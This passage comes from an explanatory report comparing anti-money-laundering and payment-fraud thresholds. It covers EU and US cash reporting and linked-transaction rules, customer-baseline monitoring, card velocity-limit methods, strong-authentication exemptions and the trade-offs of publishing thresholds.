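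One is a limit on cash payments, which Article 80 sets at €10,000, whether the payment is made in one operation or in several that "appear to be linked" (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). Member states may set lower limits. The law firm CMS's guide *New limit to large cash payments and prohibition of anonymous instruments* (2026) explains that the limit applies to people who trade in goods or provide services, whether they are accepting cash or paying with it. An American dealer who takes $12,000 in cash for a car must report it, but a European dealer will have to refuse €12,000 in cash, even if the buyer splits it into two payments of €6,000. The buyer can still pay by bank transfer.

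The limit has exceptions. McGuinness (2024), in *Answer given by Ms McGuinness on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that a person who sells a private car to another private person may still accept €10,000 or more in cash. The limit also does not apply to bank deposits, so it is not a European version of the CTR.

The other duty is customer due diligence, the checks a business makes to establish who its customer is and whether the dealings make sense. A business must check every customer with whom it has a continuing relationship. It must generally also check customers making occasional transactions of €10,000 or more, with lower thresholds for some transactions, including €3,000 for cash and €1,000 for transfers of funds. Without a rule for linked transactions, an occasional customer could avoid the checks by sending €900 twice.

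The regulation defines transactions as linked if they have the same or similar origin, destination and purpose, or "other relevant characteristics", over "a specific period", but it does not say how long that period is. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, is responsible for specifying the criteria. It published a draft in February 2026 in its *Consultation Paper Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026).

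The draft tells businesses to consider, among other things:

- whether the same person made or received the payments;
- whether the customers are relatives or business partners, or are acting in concert;
- whether they used the same device, internet address or location;
- whether the payments relate to the same invoice, booking or order;
- whether they took place through different branches or agents of the same business.

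For most businesses, the period is a "short timeframe" that depends on the nature, risks and size of the business. Currency exchange offices, money remitters and some crypto services must consider a rolling month, because supervisors had found that these sectors had particular difficulty identifying linked transactions. If someone remits €600 to a cousin on March 20 and another €600 on April 5, the total within a month is €1,200, above the €1,000 threshold, even though the total for each calendar month is only €600.

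AMLA also proposed counting transactions, whatever their size. Three or more within any 12 months would be a sign that a customer has a continuing relationship with a remitter. If there is such a relationship, the remitter must perform the checks even if every transfer is small. This could catch someone who sends €900 every three months, whom the rolling month would miss.

Under the draft, payments may be linked even if they meet none of these criteria, and meeting one does not necessarily mean they are linked. AMLA considered detailed rules for each sector but rejected them as costly, unable to adapt to new kinds of business and easier to circumvent. It made this choice without figures on costs or benefits, which it said were unavailable.

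The draft is stricter than the American rule about what a business should know. Many of the criteria apply only to information available to the business, but this includes information it should have. AMLA gives the example of the payee's name, which EU law already requires the payer's payment provider to hold. A provider that fails to record the name cannot use that failure as an excuse, whereas an American bank can use its lack of an aggregation system as one. But the business does not have to ask the customer for information that no other rule requires, so it can still benefit from knowing less.

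The standards are not yet law. On October 1, 2026, AMLA announced that it had submitted a final draft to the European Commission, which still has to adopt and publish it. The February draft would have applied from July 10, 2027, the same day as the regulation, for all businesses except those in football. The final draft would generally apply six months after it enters into force. If it enters into force later than about January 10, 2027, businesses will for a time have to apply the regulation's definition without the detailed criteria. Car dealers will never have those criteria for the cash limit, because the February draft excludes Article 80 from its scope, so they must decide from the regulation alone which payments "appear to be linked."

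The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026) said that the February draft created significant legal and operational uncertainty, and asked AMLA to treat the criteria as indicators of risk, not automatic triggers. The draft already said that no criterion was automatic. This answers part of the complaint but adds to the uncertainty, because a bank allowed to judge each case on its merits can't be sure that its supervisor will agree. Accountancy Europe's *AMLA consultation* (2026) made the more specific objection that the draft suits institutions that process transactions, while accountants mostly provide services.

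### Fixed windows compared with knowledge tests

A fixed window is easy to automate because applying it requires no judgment about the customer. It also makes a bank's decisions easy to defend, since an examiner who repeats the sum will get the same answer. But a customer can also keep track of the total and wait for the window to close before making another transaction.

A test based on knowledge can connect payments that no reasonable time window would, such as two installments on one boat several months apart. It can also keep unrelated payments separate when they fall close together. But it is only as good as the institution's information, and it gives institutions a reason to know less unless the law also specifies what they should know. It also takes more work to apply, because people have to make judgments and record their reasons.

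How a rule combines timing and knowledge matters as much as the length of its window. The bank rule requires both a shared day and knowledge, so a series of payments escapes if it fails either condition. This limits mistaken totals but misses a good deal. Under the Form 8300 rule, either condition is enough, so it misses less, but a business must keep track of its cash customers beyond the day of the sale. This broader rule is easier to justify because it leads only to a report and doesn't stop the payment.

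| Rule | What it misses | What it costs | How predictable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank CTR: same business day, and the bank knows that the cash belongs together | Cash spread over several days, and same-day cash that neither staff nor systems connect | Little for totals by account, more for connecting accounts and people | High for the window, lower for knowledge, which varies between banks |
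| Casino CTR: same gaming day, with knowledge that includes what staff find in the casino's records | Cash spread over several gaming days, and cash that no record ties to a particular gambler | Staff time to keep and compare logs | High where records are good |
| Form 8300: within 24 hours, or longer if the business knows or has reason to know of a connection | Slower purchases with no apparent connection, and purchases at branches that share no information | Some record of earlier cash buyers | High within 24 hours, low after that |
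| EU draft, most businesses: similar payments over a period that suits the business | Connections about which the business neither has nor should have information | Judgment in each case, and the risk that a supervisor disagrees | Low |
| EU draft, remittance, currency exchange and some crypto services: similar payments within a rolling month | Payments more than a month apart, unless there are enough of them to suggest a continuing relationship | At least a month of searchable records, even for small customers | High for the window, lower for deciding which payments are similar |

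## Suspicion reports and customer baselines, from the 1990s

In the 1990s Congress and the Treasury added the SAR to cover cases that the CTR misses, such as the three deposits of $8,000 on separate days. A bank files a SAR mainly because it suspects something is wrong, though amounts still play a small part.

A CTR also leaves out much of what bank staff notice. It may record that a car wash deposited $15,000 in cash, but not that the teller drives past the car wash every day and has never seen it open.

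Congress authorized the new report in the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992. The same law let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, according to FinCEN's proposal to rewrite those standards (FinCEN, 2026). A program needed internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Congress made these programs mandatory in 2001.

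Banks must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, or that the customer is trying to evade a rule such as the CTR. They must also report a transaction that is out of character for the customer if they can find no reasonable explanation. To judge whether a transaction is out of character, a bank needs a baseline of the activity it expects from that customer. FinCEN's 2016 rules therefore require banks to understand the purpose of each customer relationship, develop a risk profile from it and keep monitoring transactions.

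### From alert to report

Suppose a salaried worker who rarely handles cash makes the three $8,000 deposits. The bank's monitoring software checks recent transactions against rules, whose exact settings banks keep secret, and produces an alert. A teller who finds the deposits odd can also refer them for review.

An analyst then compares the alert with the customer's file. If a note shows that the customer has just sold a boat for $24,000, the analyst can close the alert in minutes. Otherwise the alert becomes a case, and an investigator reads several months of transactions in all the customer's accounts, searches public records and may ask the branch to speak to the customer. The branch must be careful in that conversation because a bank may not reveal that it has filed a SAR. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that FinCEN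 and the banking agencies confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may still ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money.

If the suspicion remains, the bank files a SAR, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts behind it. The report includes a written explanation of what happened and why it seems suspicious. Filing the report does not freeze the money.

FinCEN and the banking agencies tried to reduce this work in October 2025 by publishing answers to common questions. They wanted banks to stop "needlessly expending resources" on efforts that don't help investigators, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. According to PYMNTS, a bank need not file a SAR just because a customer's cash adds up to around $10,000. It also need not routinely re-review an account after each SAR, or document every decision not to file one. Dropping the documentation saves time but leaves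 less material for checking later whether analysts closed the wrong alerts.

### The same limit for everyone, or a different one for each customer

A uniform monitoring rule applies one limit to all customers. A baseline rule asks how far a customer has departed from their own past, or from a peer group of similar customers. In its simplest form, the software calculates

z = (amount − mean) ÷ standard deviation

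For monthly cash deposits, the amount is this month's total and the mean is the customer's average over, say, the previous twelve months. The standard deviation measures how much those months typically differ from the average. The software produces an alert when z exceeds a cutoff chosen by the bank, such as 3.

Suppose a restaurant's account and a salaried worker's account each receive $24,000 of criminal cash in the same month. The figures below are invented.

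| | Restaurant | Salaried worker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean monthly cash deposits | $170,000 | $300 |
| Standard deviation | $12,000 | $300 |
| This month's cash deposits | $194,000 | $24,300 |
| Uniform rule: alert above $50,000 | Alert | No alert |
| z | 2 | 80 |
| Baseline rule: alert if z is above 3 | No alert | Alert |

The uniform rule produces an alert on the restaurant every month, whether or not anything is wrong, and misses the worker. Lowering the limit to $20,000 would catch the worker, but also every shop and bar that banks more than that in a month. The baseline rule easily catches the worker but misses the criminal cash in the restaurant's account, because the restaurant's takings vary so much.

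With a cutoff of 3, the worker triggers an alert above $1,200 a month and the restaurant only above $206,000. In an average month, the restaurant could add $36,000 without an alert, 40 times as much as the worker. A baseline rule gives the most room to businesses with large, variable cash takings, where a launderer can also most easily mix in criminal cash.

The formula also works poorly for customers who deposit little or no cash. If the worker had never deposited any cash, the standard deviation would be zero and z would be undefined. If the worker had deposited only a few dollars now and then, a $200 birthday present could produce a very large z. The bank can avoid this by ignoring deposits below a minimum amount.

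### Where baselines fail, and what banks can do about it

A new customer has no history, so the bank can base the first baseline on the cash deposits the customer predicted when opening the account, or on a peer group such as restaurants of similar size. But a launderer can overstate the expected takings, and a peer group is reliable only if the bank has classified its customers correctly. A nightclub listed as a restaurant may appear to deposit far too much cash.

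Peer groups are more useful against a criminal pattern that has gone on for years. Suppose a car wash has mixed in criminal cash since the day it opened and deposits about $90,000 every month. Its z relative to its own past is close to 0. If similar car washes average $40,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, its z relative to them is 5. Peer comparison works less well if the bank has few other car washes as customers, or if several of them launder money too.

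Slow growth is harder to detect. Suppose the restaurant's deposits rise by $5,000 every month, and the bank always compares the latest month with the previous twelve. The mean rises with the deposits, and so does the standard deviation, because the twelve months now differ more from one another. After a year the restaurant deposits $230,000 a month, $60,000 more than at the start, yet z has never gone above about 2.

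Once all twelve comparison months fall within a steady rise, z settles at about 1.9, however steep the rise is. A steeper rise would trigger an alert in its first months, but if nobody acted on that alert, the software would eventually treat the growth as normal.

One remedy is to freeze the reference period. If the bank keeps comparing the restaurant with its original year, z passes 3 in the eighth month and reaches 5 in the twelfth. But an honest restaurant that is doing well triggers the same alert, and inflation will eventually raise every business's deposits. Someone therefore has to find out why the deposits have grown before approving a new reference period.

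A hard cap limits the damage if that person approves too readily. The bank could review the restaurant whenever its monthly deposits exceed $250,000, whatever its history. The CTR threshold already works similarly for daily cash.

These remedies do little for people whose lives change. Someone who sells a truck for cash, or a couple who receive cash as wedding presents, will look unusual compared with both their own past and their peers. The bank's response to an alert matters more to them than the formula behind it. An analyst's review does them no harm, but if the bank closes the account, they may be unable to pay their rent.

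These comparisons also cover only one customer at a time, so they can't detect a sum that someone has spread across many people's accounts.

### How many alerts are false

Most customers are honest, so even a rule that rarely flags an honest customer can produce many false alerts. If customers' monthly deposits followed a bell curve, about 1 in 740 would exceed a z of 3. A bank with a million customers would get about 1,350 alerts a month from this one rule even if none of them were criminals. Real deposits probably have more extreme months than a bell curve predicts, which would make the number higher.

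Measured evidence is scarce because bank transactions are confidential, so *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) created an artificial data set. It contains 1,090,173 transactions by simulated customers whose spending habits were based on Australian statistics. About 0.16% of the transactions were laundering, including structuring. The detection software combined fixed rules with machine learning, and used features such as the relative size of a payment and how quickly payments followed one another. In tests, it found 97% of the laundering transactions, and 84% of the transactions it flagged were laundering.

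These results would be excellent for a bank, but the 84% would fall if laundering were rarer. Huda and colleagues cite an estimate of one laundering transaction in 21,000 at some banks, about 34 times rarer than in their data. Suppose the test data contained the same share of laundering as the full set, and the software made errors at the same rates at such a bank. Out of 21 million transactions, 1,000 would be laundering, and the software would find 970 of them. It would also flag about 6,200 innocent transactions, so about one alert in seven would be correct.

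The software could well perform worse at a real bank, because the researchers designed both the simulated launderers and the software that caught them, and they knew which transactions were criminal. They also tried the software on a second data set, which was artificial too.

A bank rarely learns whether an alert concerned a real crime. It can count how many alerts led to a SAR, but analysts may dismiss an alert about a real crime or file a SAR mainly out of caution. Court (2026) testified to Congress in May that vague filing expectations encourage over-reporting. Software trained on analysts' past decisions will therefore also reproduce their mistakes.

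### FinCEN's proposed program rule of 2026

If most alerts are false, a bank has to decide which customers deserve more of its analysts' time. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 called for financial institutions to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed writing this into its regulations (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). It withdrew a 2024 proposal whose weaker wording had left banks worried that examiners would penalise them for shifting resources. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the announcement that Washington had asked institutions to measure success by "the volume of paperwork".

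A bank would still have to develop a customer risk profile and monitor transactions, but it could vary its monitoring with less fear of criticism. In the example above, it might lower the restaurant's cutoff from 3 to 1.5 and raise the worker's from 3 to 6. The rule would then catch the extra $24,000 in both accounts and ignore a $1,500 cash gift to the worker, which the old cutoff would have flagged. But if the restaurant's legitimate takings followed a bell curve, they would trigger a false alert in about one month in fifteen.

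FinCEN would leave decisions about risk largely to the banks because, in its view, they know their customers better than the government does. But a bank's program would not meet the standard if the bank kept treating a type of customer as low-risk after its own testing showed that type to be high-risk. Banks should also consider whether possible structuring is connected to other crimes, such as drug trafficking, before dismissing it as being of little value to investigators. This is compatible with the answers of October 2025, since a pattern can be worth reviewing even if the bank doesn't have to report it.

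The proposal would also change when regulators can punish a bank. It separates establishing a program, which means designing it properly and keeping it up to date, from carrying it out. Once a bank had established its program, regulators could take major action under the program rule only for "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. Monitoring software that missed a large share of the bank's transactions might qualify, but one analyst wrongly closing one alert presumably would not. The banking agencies would also have to notify FinCEN at least 30 days before taking significant supervisory action under the authority it delegates to them.

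This seems a sensible way to treat individual mistakes. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, and a bank that fears punishment for each one it misses has good reason to report anything doubtful. The greater danger is that a bank could design its program around the conclusion that risk is low wherever monitoring would be expensive. Examiners would have limited room to disagree as long as the bank's reasoning looked sound. FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs" that only appear to meet the requirements, but preventing them would depend heavily on how firmly examiners tested the risk assessments.

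The proposal also encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI. Banks that experiment responsibly would face no extra risk of major action solely for using new technology. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that House Republicans urged FinCEN in June 2026 to finalise the rule and encourage AI-driven risk monitoring. Better software could reduce false alerts, but it would have the same shortage of confirmed cases to train on.

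The rule is not final, and Morrison Foerster still described it as a proposal on October 26. Comments closed on June 9, and FinCEN has announced no target date for finishing the rule, according to the accounting firm BDO. The Federal Reserve published its own version in July, without the requirement to consult FinCEN before acting. Banks would have about a year to comply. BDO expects the rule to take legal effect soon after publication, with compliance due later, while the consultancy K2 Integrity says it would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it.

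### Counting how long the bank has known a customer

In September 2026 Bessent told lawmakers that the Treasury was working on higher reporting thresholds based on how long a bank has known the customer. He presented this as a way to reduce the burden on community banks, PYMNTS reported. The Treasury was still considering the idea and had not proposed a rule.

If the Treasury applied customer baselines to the currency transaction report (CTR), the reporting rule would no longer be fully uniform. When two customers each deposited $12,000 in cash on the same day, the bank might report the one who opened an account last month but not the one who has been a customer for twenty years.

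This makes some sense, because ten years of deposits give a better estimate of a customer's normal activity than three months do, and staff at a small bank may know the customer's business well. But tenure does not show that the past activity was lawful. A car wash that had laundered money for fifteen years would qualify for the higher threshold, and so might a criminal who bought an established business and kept its account. The Treasury could reduce the first problem by making the higher threshold depend on a comparison with similar businesses, and the second by counting tenure from the date of sale when a business changes hands. Recent immigrants, young adults and people who had just switched banks would still be reported more often than established customers for depositing the same amount of cash.

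## Velocity limits in card and online payments

A bank files a cash report after the money is in the account. A card issuer has a better chance of preventing a loss because the shop asks for its approval before completing a payment. The issuer usually has no more than a few seconds to respond, but in that time its software can add the payment to the card's earlier ones and refuse it if the total exceeds a velocity limit.

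Suppose a thief with a stolen card number tries to buy five $200 gift cards within ten minutes. Under a limit of $500 an hour, the issuer approves the first two and refuses the rest.

Blocking is harder to do well than reporting because a velocity check needs a correct total at the moment of each payment. For a CTR, a bank can add up the day's cash transactions in the evening and correct mistakes before filing. If a card has spent $400 of a $500 limit and two $100 payments arrive at the same instant, badly designed software may read $400 both times and approve both. To prevent this, the software has to check the total and add the new payment in a single step before it processes the next one.

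The agreed text of the European Union's new Payment Services Regulation, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require the payer's bank or other payment provider to monitor each transaction before executing it. A provider that failed to do so would be liable for the payer's loss, and the provider would have to prove that it did the monitoring. The text does not require any particular velocity limit.

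### What a check counts, and for whom

The simplest velocity checks count payments or add up their value. Others count failed attempts, such as wrong security codes. Some count new payees, because someone who takes over an account often sends the money to people its owner has never paid. Every check also needs a key to group activity by, which can be a card, an account, a device, an internet or delivery address, or a recipient.

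The key that a velocity check counts by, such as the card or the device, can matter more than the limit. Some fraudsters test large volumes of card numbers to find ones that work, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Suppose one person at a laptop tries 300 stolen numbers at an online shop, with a $1 purchase on each. A check on each card would count one small payment and not flag it, while a check on the laptop or its internet address would count 300 attempts, many of them failures.

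However, an IP address doesn't reliably identify one person. A whole dormitory may share one, so the same check could block students when concert tickets go on sale. An AI agent that places several orders in a minute for its owner may also look like a card tester.

A check on the recipient can catch patterns that checks on individual payers miss. If forty strangers each send €400 to a newly opened account within an hour, none of them has made an unusual number of payments, but the account has received €16,000. The EU text requires the recipient's provider to monitor transactions too, before it makes the money available. The text also lets the payer's provider use the payment history, the device, the range of internet addresses and the recipient's account number, which covers most of the keys above.

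### Four ways to keep the total

Velocity checks on value generally approve a payment of amount a if

U + a ≤ L

where L is the limit and U is the amount already counting against it. The four common methods differ in how U falls again after a payment. The examples below use a limit of $500, and refused payments don't count.

**Fixed window.** U is the sum of all payments since the last midnight, and at midnight it returns to zero. The software needs to store only one total per card and the date. But a customer can spend $500 at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 at 12:05 a.m., so a limit of $500 a day lets $1,000 through in ten minutes. (The business-day window for cash has the same flaw.)

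**Sliding window.** U is the sum of all payments in the 24 hours before the new one:

U(t) = sum of aᵢ for every payment i with t − 24 hours < tᵢ ≤ t

Here aᵢ is the amount of payment i and tᵢ is its time. At 12:05 a.m. the first $500 is only ten minutes old, so the software refuses the second. No 24-hour period can contain more than $500. But the software has to store the time and amount of every payment for a day, which takes a lot of storage across millions of cards. Hourly subtotals take less storage but make the window slightly inexact.

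**Token bucket.** Imagine a bucket that holds up to C dollars' worth of tokens. Each payment removes its own amount, and tokens return at a steady rate of r dollars an hour until the bucket is full. If the bucket held B dollars after the last payment, then Δt hours later it holds

min(C, B + rΔt)

The software approves a payment if the bucket holds enough to cover it. In the notation above, L is C, and U is the empty part of the bucket. Over any period T, the payments can total at most

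C + rT

which is a full bucket plus everything that flows in. With C = $500 and r = $500 ÷ 24, or about $20.83 an hour, that comes to about $503 in ten minutes but $1,000 in 24 hours. A bank that wants to allow no more than $500 in any 24 hours could halve both numbers, but the customer could then never make a single payment above $250.

**Exponentially decaying sum.** Every past payment still counts, but for less and less:

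U(t) = sum of aᵢ × e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

The constant τ sets how quickly old payments fade. If τ is 24 hours, a $500 payment counts as $303 after 12 hours, $184 after a day and $68 after two days. The software needs to store only the last sum and its time. For each new payment, it multiplies the old sum by e^(−Δt/τ) and adds the new amount. Over a period T the payments can total at most L(1 + T/τ), which with these settings is the same as for the token bucket. But someone who pays once a day and spends $500 on the first day can spend only $316 on each later day, while the other three methods allow $500 every day.

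The table shows six attempted payments of $250 under each of the four methods. Each dollar figure is the amount counted against the $500 limit just before the payment.

| Time | Fixed window | Sliding window | Token bucket | Decaying sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 11:50 p.m. | $0, approved | $0, approved | $0, approved | $0, approved |
| Monday 11:55 p.m. | $250, approved | $250, approved | $248, approved | $249, approved |
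| Tuesday 12:05 a.m. | $0, approved | $500, refused | $495, refused | $496, refused |
| Tuesday 12:10 a.m. | $250, approved | $500, refused | $493, refused | $494, refused |
| Tuesday noon | $500, refused | $500, refused | $247, approved | $302, refused |
| Tuesday 6 p.m. | $500, refused | $500, refused | $372, refused | $235, approved |
| Total approved | $1,000 | $500 | $750 | $750 |

Only the fixed window fails around midnight. The sliding window is the strictest here and is easy to explain to a customer as "no more than $500 in any 24 hours". But after a large payment, it restores none of the allowance that payment used for a whole day, then restores it all at once. The token bucket and the decaying sum restore the allowance gradually, which suits a customer who spends heavily one evening and needs groceries the next afternoon.

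Like the daily total for cash reports, all four methods limit the rate of spending, not its overall amount. A bank can add a second limit with a longer window, such as $3,000 a month, but that limit also renews.

### A total that only a check can reset

EU rules on small payments use a running total that does not fall over time. The rules require strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, which means proof of identity in at least two ways, such as a card and its PIN, or a phone and a fingerprint. Because doing this every time would slow down purchases, providers may skip it for small payments until the total or the number of payments exceeds a limit.

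A contactless payment in a shop can skip strong authentication if it is no more than €50 and the payments since the last strong authentication either total no more than €150 or number no more than five, according to *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a copy of the rules on the UK's legislation website. For small remote payments, such as online purchases, the limits are €30 for each payment and either €100 in total or five payments since the last strong authentication.

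The provider may choose between the total and the count, according to the EBA's answer to a bank's question in *Contactless payments at point of sale*. A thief who steals a card just after its owner has entered the PIN could take €150 in three €50 payments before needing the PIN if the provider uses the total, or €250 in five payments if it uses the count. A customer who buys a €2 coffee every day could go 75 days without a PIN under the total but only five under the count.

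The total therefore seems the better choice for most cards, since it limits theft more tightly and interrupts small purchases less often. The count is stricter only when payments average less than €30, and less money is at risk in those cases. A bank can also ask for a PIN before the card reaches either limit if something looks wrong.

Unlike a time-based limit, this rule doesn't let a thief regain the full allowance by waiting. If nobody has entered the PIN, €150 spent in January still counts in June. Entering the PIN restores the allowance in seconds, so the rule distinguishes cardholders from thieves who don't have it better than any time window could. However, each card has its own running total, so someone who steals a wallet with three cards gets three allowances.

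Another exemption lets providers with low fraud rates skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €500 if their analysis shows that the payment is low-risk. The EBA and ECB found that providers rarely used this exemption for remote credit transfers (payments sent directly from one account to another), but that its use was growing.

These amounts may change under the new Payment Services Regulation, which does not set them itself. It requires the EBA to draft new exemptions within a year of its entry into force, taking into account the risk of fraud, the amount, how often a payment recurs, how the customer pays, and whether the payer is a consumer.

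The regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on December 1, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) lists the final vote for December 14. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force (PwC Legal, 2026), so probably not before late 2028.

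### The UK drops its fixed contactless limits

The UK kept the structure of the EU's contactless rule after leaving the EU but raised the amounts. Until March 2026, a contactless card payment could not exceed £100, and the customer had to pass strong authentication after £300 or five consecutive payments, according to *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay were already exempt from the £100 limit.

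FStech's *FCA contactless limit removal takes effect* reported that on March 19, 2026, the FCA removed the limit on each contactless payment and the limits on the running total. Banks and payment firms with strong fraud controls can now set their own limits. The change could affect many payments, since almost 95% of eligible in-store card transactions in 2024 were contactless, according to Barclays research cited in the FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*.

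Little has changed so far for people paying in shops. The trade association UK Finance told cardholders that most of them would see no immediate difference, and said the old limits were still in place.

The new rule replaces fixed amounts with a judgment about risk. When the FCA proposed it, the law firm Linklaters explained that guidance would help firms decide which payments were low-risk, partly based on the payer's normal behaviour. Banks use similar customer baselines to look for money laundering, and this one has the same weakness. A thief can spend more without the payments looking unusual on the card of a parent who spends £180 at the supermarket every Saturday than on the card of a student who has never spent more than £30.

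A fixed limit caps the loss even if the bank misjudges the customer, but a bank that relies on judgment alone may not learn of its mistakes until they show up in its fraud figures. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), FCA guidance treats a significant rise in fraud as a possible sign that a firm is applying the exemption to payments that don't qualify. Firms must also consider how their limits affect vulnerable customers. Most banks have kept their old limits, so there is still little evidence on whether judgment works as well as a running total did.

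### Limits that customers set for themselves

A PIN gives no protection if a fraudster persuades the customer to enter it. The EBA and ECB attributed 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 to manipulation of the payer, up from 65% in 2023. Instant transfers make this fraud harder to undo, because the money reaches the recipient's account within seconds. The EU's 2024 regulation on instant payments therefore lets customers set a maximum for these transfers, per payment or per day.

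The new Payment Services Regulation would extend the idea to other ways of paying. Providers would have to offer limits per transaction or over a set period, and customers could choose different limits for different payment methods. If a payment would exceed the limit, the provider would have to refuse it, explain why, and say how to change the limit. The provider would not be allowed to change the limit on its own initiative.

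Raising the limit remotely, such as in an app, requires strong authentication, and the increase takes effect only after four hours unless the customer has chosen a different delay. Without a delay, the limit would do little against a caller who persuades the customer to raise it.

Suppose a woman has limited her transfers to €300 a day. At 2 p.m. a man calls, claims to be from her bank's fraud department, and persuades her to raise the limit to €10,000 to move her savings to a "safe" account. Her bank notifies her of the request at once, but she can't send the €10,000 until 6 p.m. If the caller tells her to switch off the delay, that also takes four hours. The delay gives her time to call her bank or tell her husband about the conversation.

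This approach should work best against frauds that depend on urgency. It protects much less against someone who spends weeks gaining a victim's trust, since a four-hour delay would hardly matter. It also protects only people who set a limit. Customers can switch off the delay in advance, and those who find it annoying probably will.

The same four-hour delay would apply when someone activates a bank's mobile app remotely. This covers a different fraud, in which the criminal installs the app on their own phone using the victim's details and doesn't need the victim to send anything.

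### Fraud losses and wrongly declined payments

Payment fraud in the EU, Norway and Iceland came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, according to the EBA and ECB. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of this and card payments for €1.3 billion. But fraud made up a much larger share of card payments by value, about €33 in every €100,000, compared with roughly €1 for credit transfers. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud and 38% of those from card fraud.

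When both sides' providers were in the area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's provider was outside the area, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. This suggests that authentication prevents a good deal of card fraud, but providers choose which payments to exempt, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Credit transfers, by contrast, have a higher fraud rate with strong authentication than without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to providers authenticating the larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt ones go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems.

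Among the exempt credit transfers, those to recipients the customer had put on a trusted list had a relatively high fraud rate. A velocity check that counts only new payees would miss transfers to these recipients once they were on the list.

None of these figures isolates the effect of velocity limits, which providers use alongside many other controls. There is even less evidence on the honest payments that such controls block. The European statistics count fraudulent payments but omit honest ones that a provider refused. The new regulation would add data on refunds, including refused ones, but not on wrongly declined payments. A provider may not know how many payments it wrongly declines, since a customer whose card fails may pay with another card.

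The fraud rate shows how accurate a velocity check would have to be. About 15 in every 100,000 card payments were fraudulent in 2024. If a check stopped 12 of those 15 and wrongly refused one in 1,000 honest payments, it would refuse about 100 honest payments, or eight for each fraud it stopped. To stop more frauds than honest payments, it would have to refuse fewer than about one in 8,300 honest payments.

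Eight refusals for each fraud may still be worthwhile if the frauds are large and the customers can easily pay another way. For the bank, it also depends on who bears the loss. According to The Portugal Brief, the new EU rules would make banks refund consumers who paid a fraudster posing as their own bank, unless the bank has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence. Banks would then have a stronger financial reason to refuse doubtful transfers, and some honest customers would find it harder to send money.

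For card payments, the bank can often avoid the choice by asking for authentication instead of refusing the payment. In the example, most of the 100 honest customers would spend a few seconds entering a PIN or approving the payment on their phones, and a thief who had only the card number could not continue.

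## Published and secret thresholds

The $10,000 cash threshold is in a published regulation, and a teller may explain it to any customer who asks. The EU likewise publishes the amounts above which a contactless payment needs a PIN. Banks usually keep their fraud limits and alert rules confidential. According to *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023), banks generally set secret alert thresholds below $10,000 because they know that criminals split cash to stay under that amount. A single deposit of $9,500 therefore triggers no CTR but may still produce an alert, and the customer can't tell whether it has.

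### The case for publishing

Publishing a threshold gives people fair notice, which the First Circuit found missing in Anzalone's case. Prosecutors could hardly charge someone with structuring to avoid a secret reporting threshold, because the offence requires that the person knew the rule.

People can also comply with a published rule and contest mistakes. A shop owner who plans to deposit $12,000 knows to bring a driver's license. If the bank reports $12,000 when she deposited $9,200, she can prove the error with her receipts. A customer whose transfer fails under a secret limit can't tell whether the bank made a mistake or gave her a lower limit than her neighbor. Outsiders can't easily check secret limits either. Jensen and colleagues had access to a bank's real transactions but could not publish its thresholds or even name the types of transaction they studied.

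A known threshold also leads people who split cash to deposit a narrow range of amounts, which banks can look for. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a conference paper on laundering during the pandemic, describes financial institutions as adept at detecting deposits split to stay below the reporting threshold. Lincoln Daily News reported that the Justice Department prosecuted 787 structuring cases against 1,126 defendants between 2009 and 2014. Those figures don't measure how much structuring banks miss. Honest businesses also make deposits just below the threshold, such as $9,000.

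### Trades just below a known threshold

The case for secrecy is that anyone who knows the threshold knows how much they can move without triggering it. Economists test whether people use that knowledge by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of transactions just below a threshold. They fit a smooth curve to the number of transactions at amounts further from the threshold, use it to estimate how many would otherwise fall just below, and compare that estimate with the actual number.

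*How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) applied this method to cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, called on exchanges to verify the identity of customers who trade at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted that threshold, some required exchanges to check every customer, and some had no rule yet. Nershi collected Bitcoin and Ethereum trades from July 1 to September 3, 2020, and analysed 22 exchanges.

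Where the threshold applied, trades bunched below it in every combination of cryptocurrency and ordinary currency except Ethereum traded for yen, or five of the six. Nershi found no significant bunching below 1,000 on exchanges that checked everyone or on those with no duty to check anyone. If customers simply liked amounts such as $990, trades should have bunched on those exchanges too.

The size of the effect is less clear. Nershi describes it as two to three times as many trades as expected in the $100 below the threshold, and eight times as many for Bitcoin traded for yen. But the paper's formula divides the excess across that whole range by the number expected in a single $10 band, so an estimate of 2 to 3 means only 20% to 30% more trades than expected, and an estimate of 8 means 80% more.

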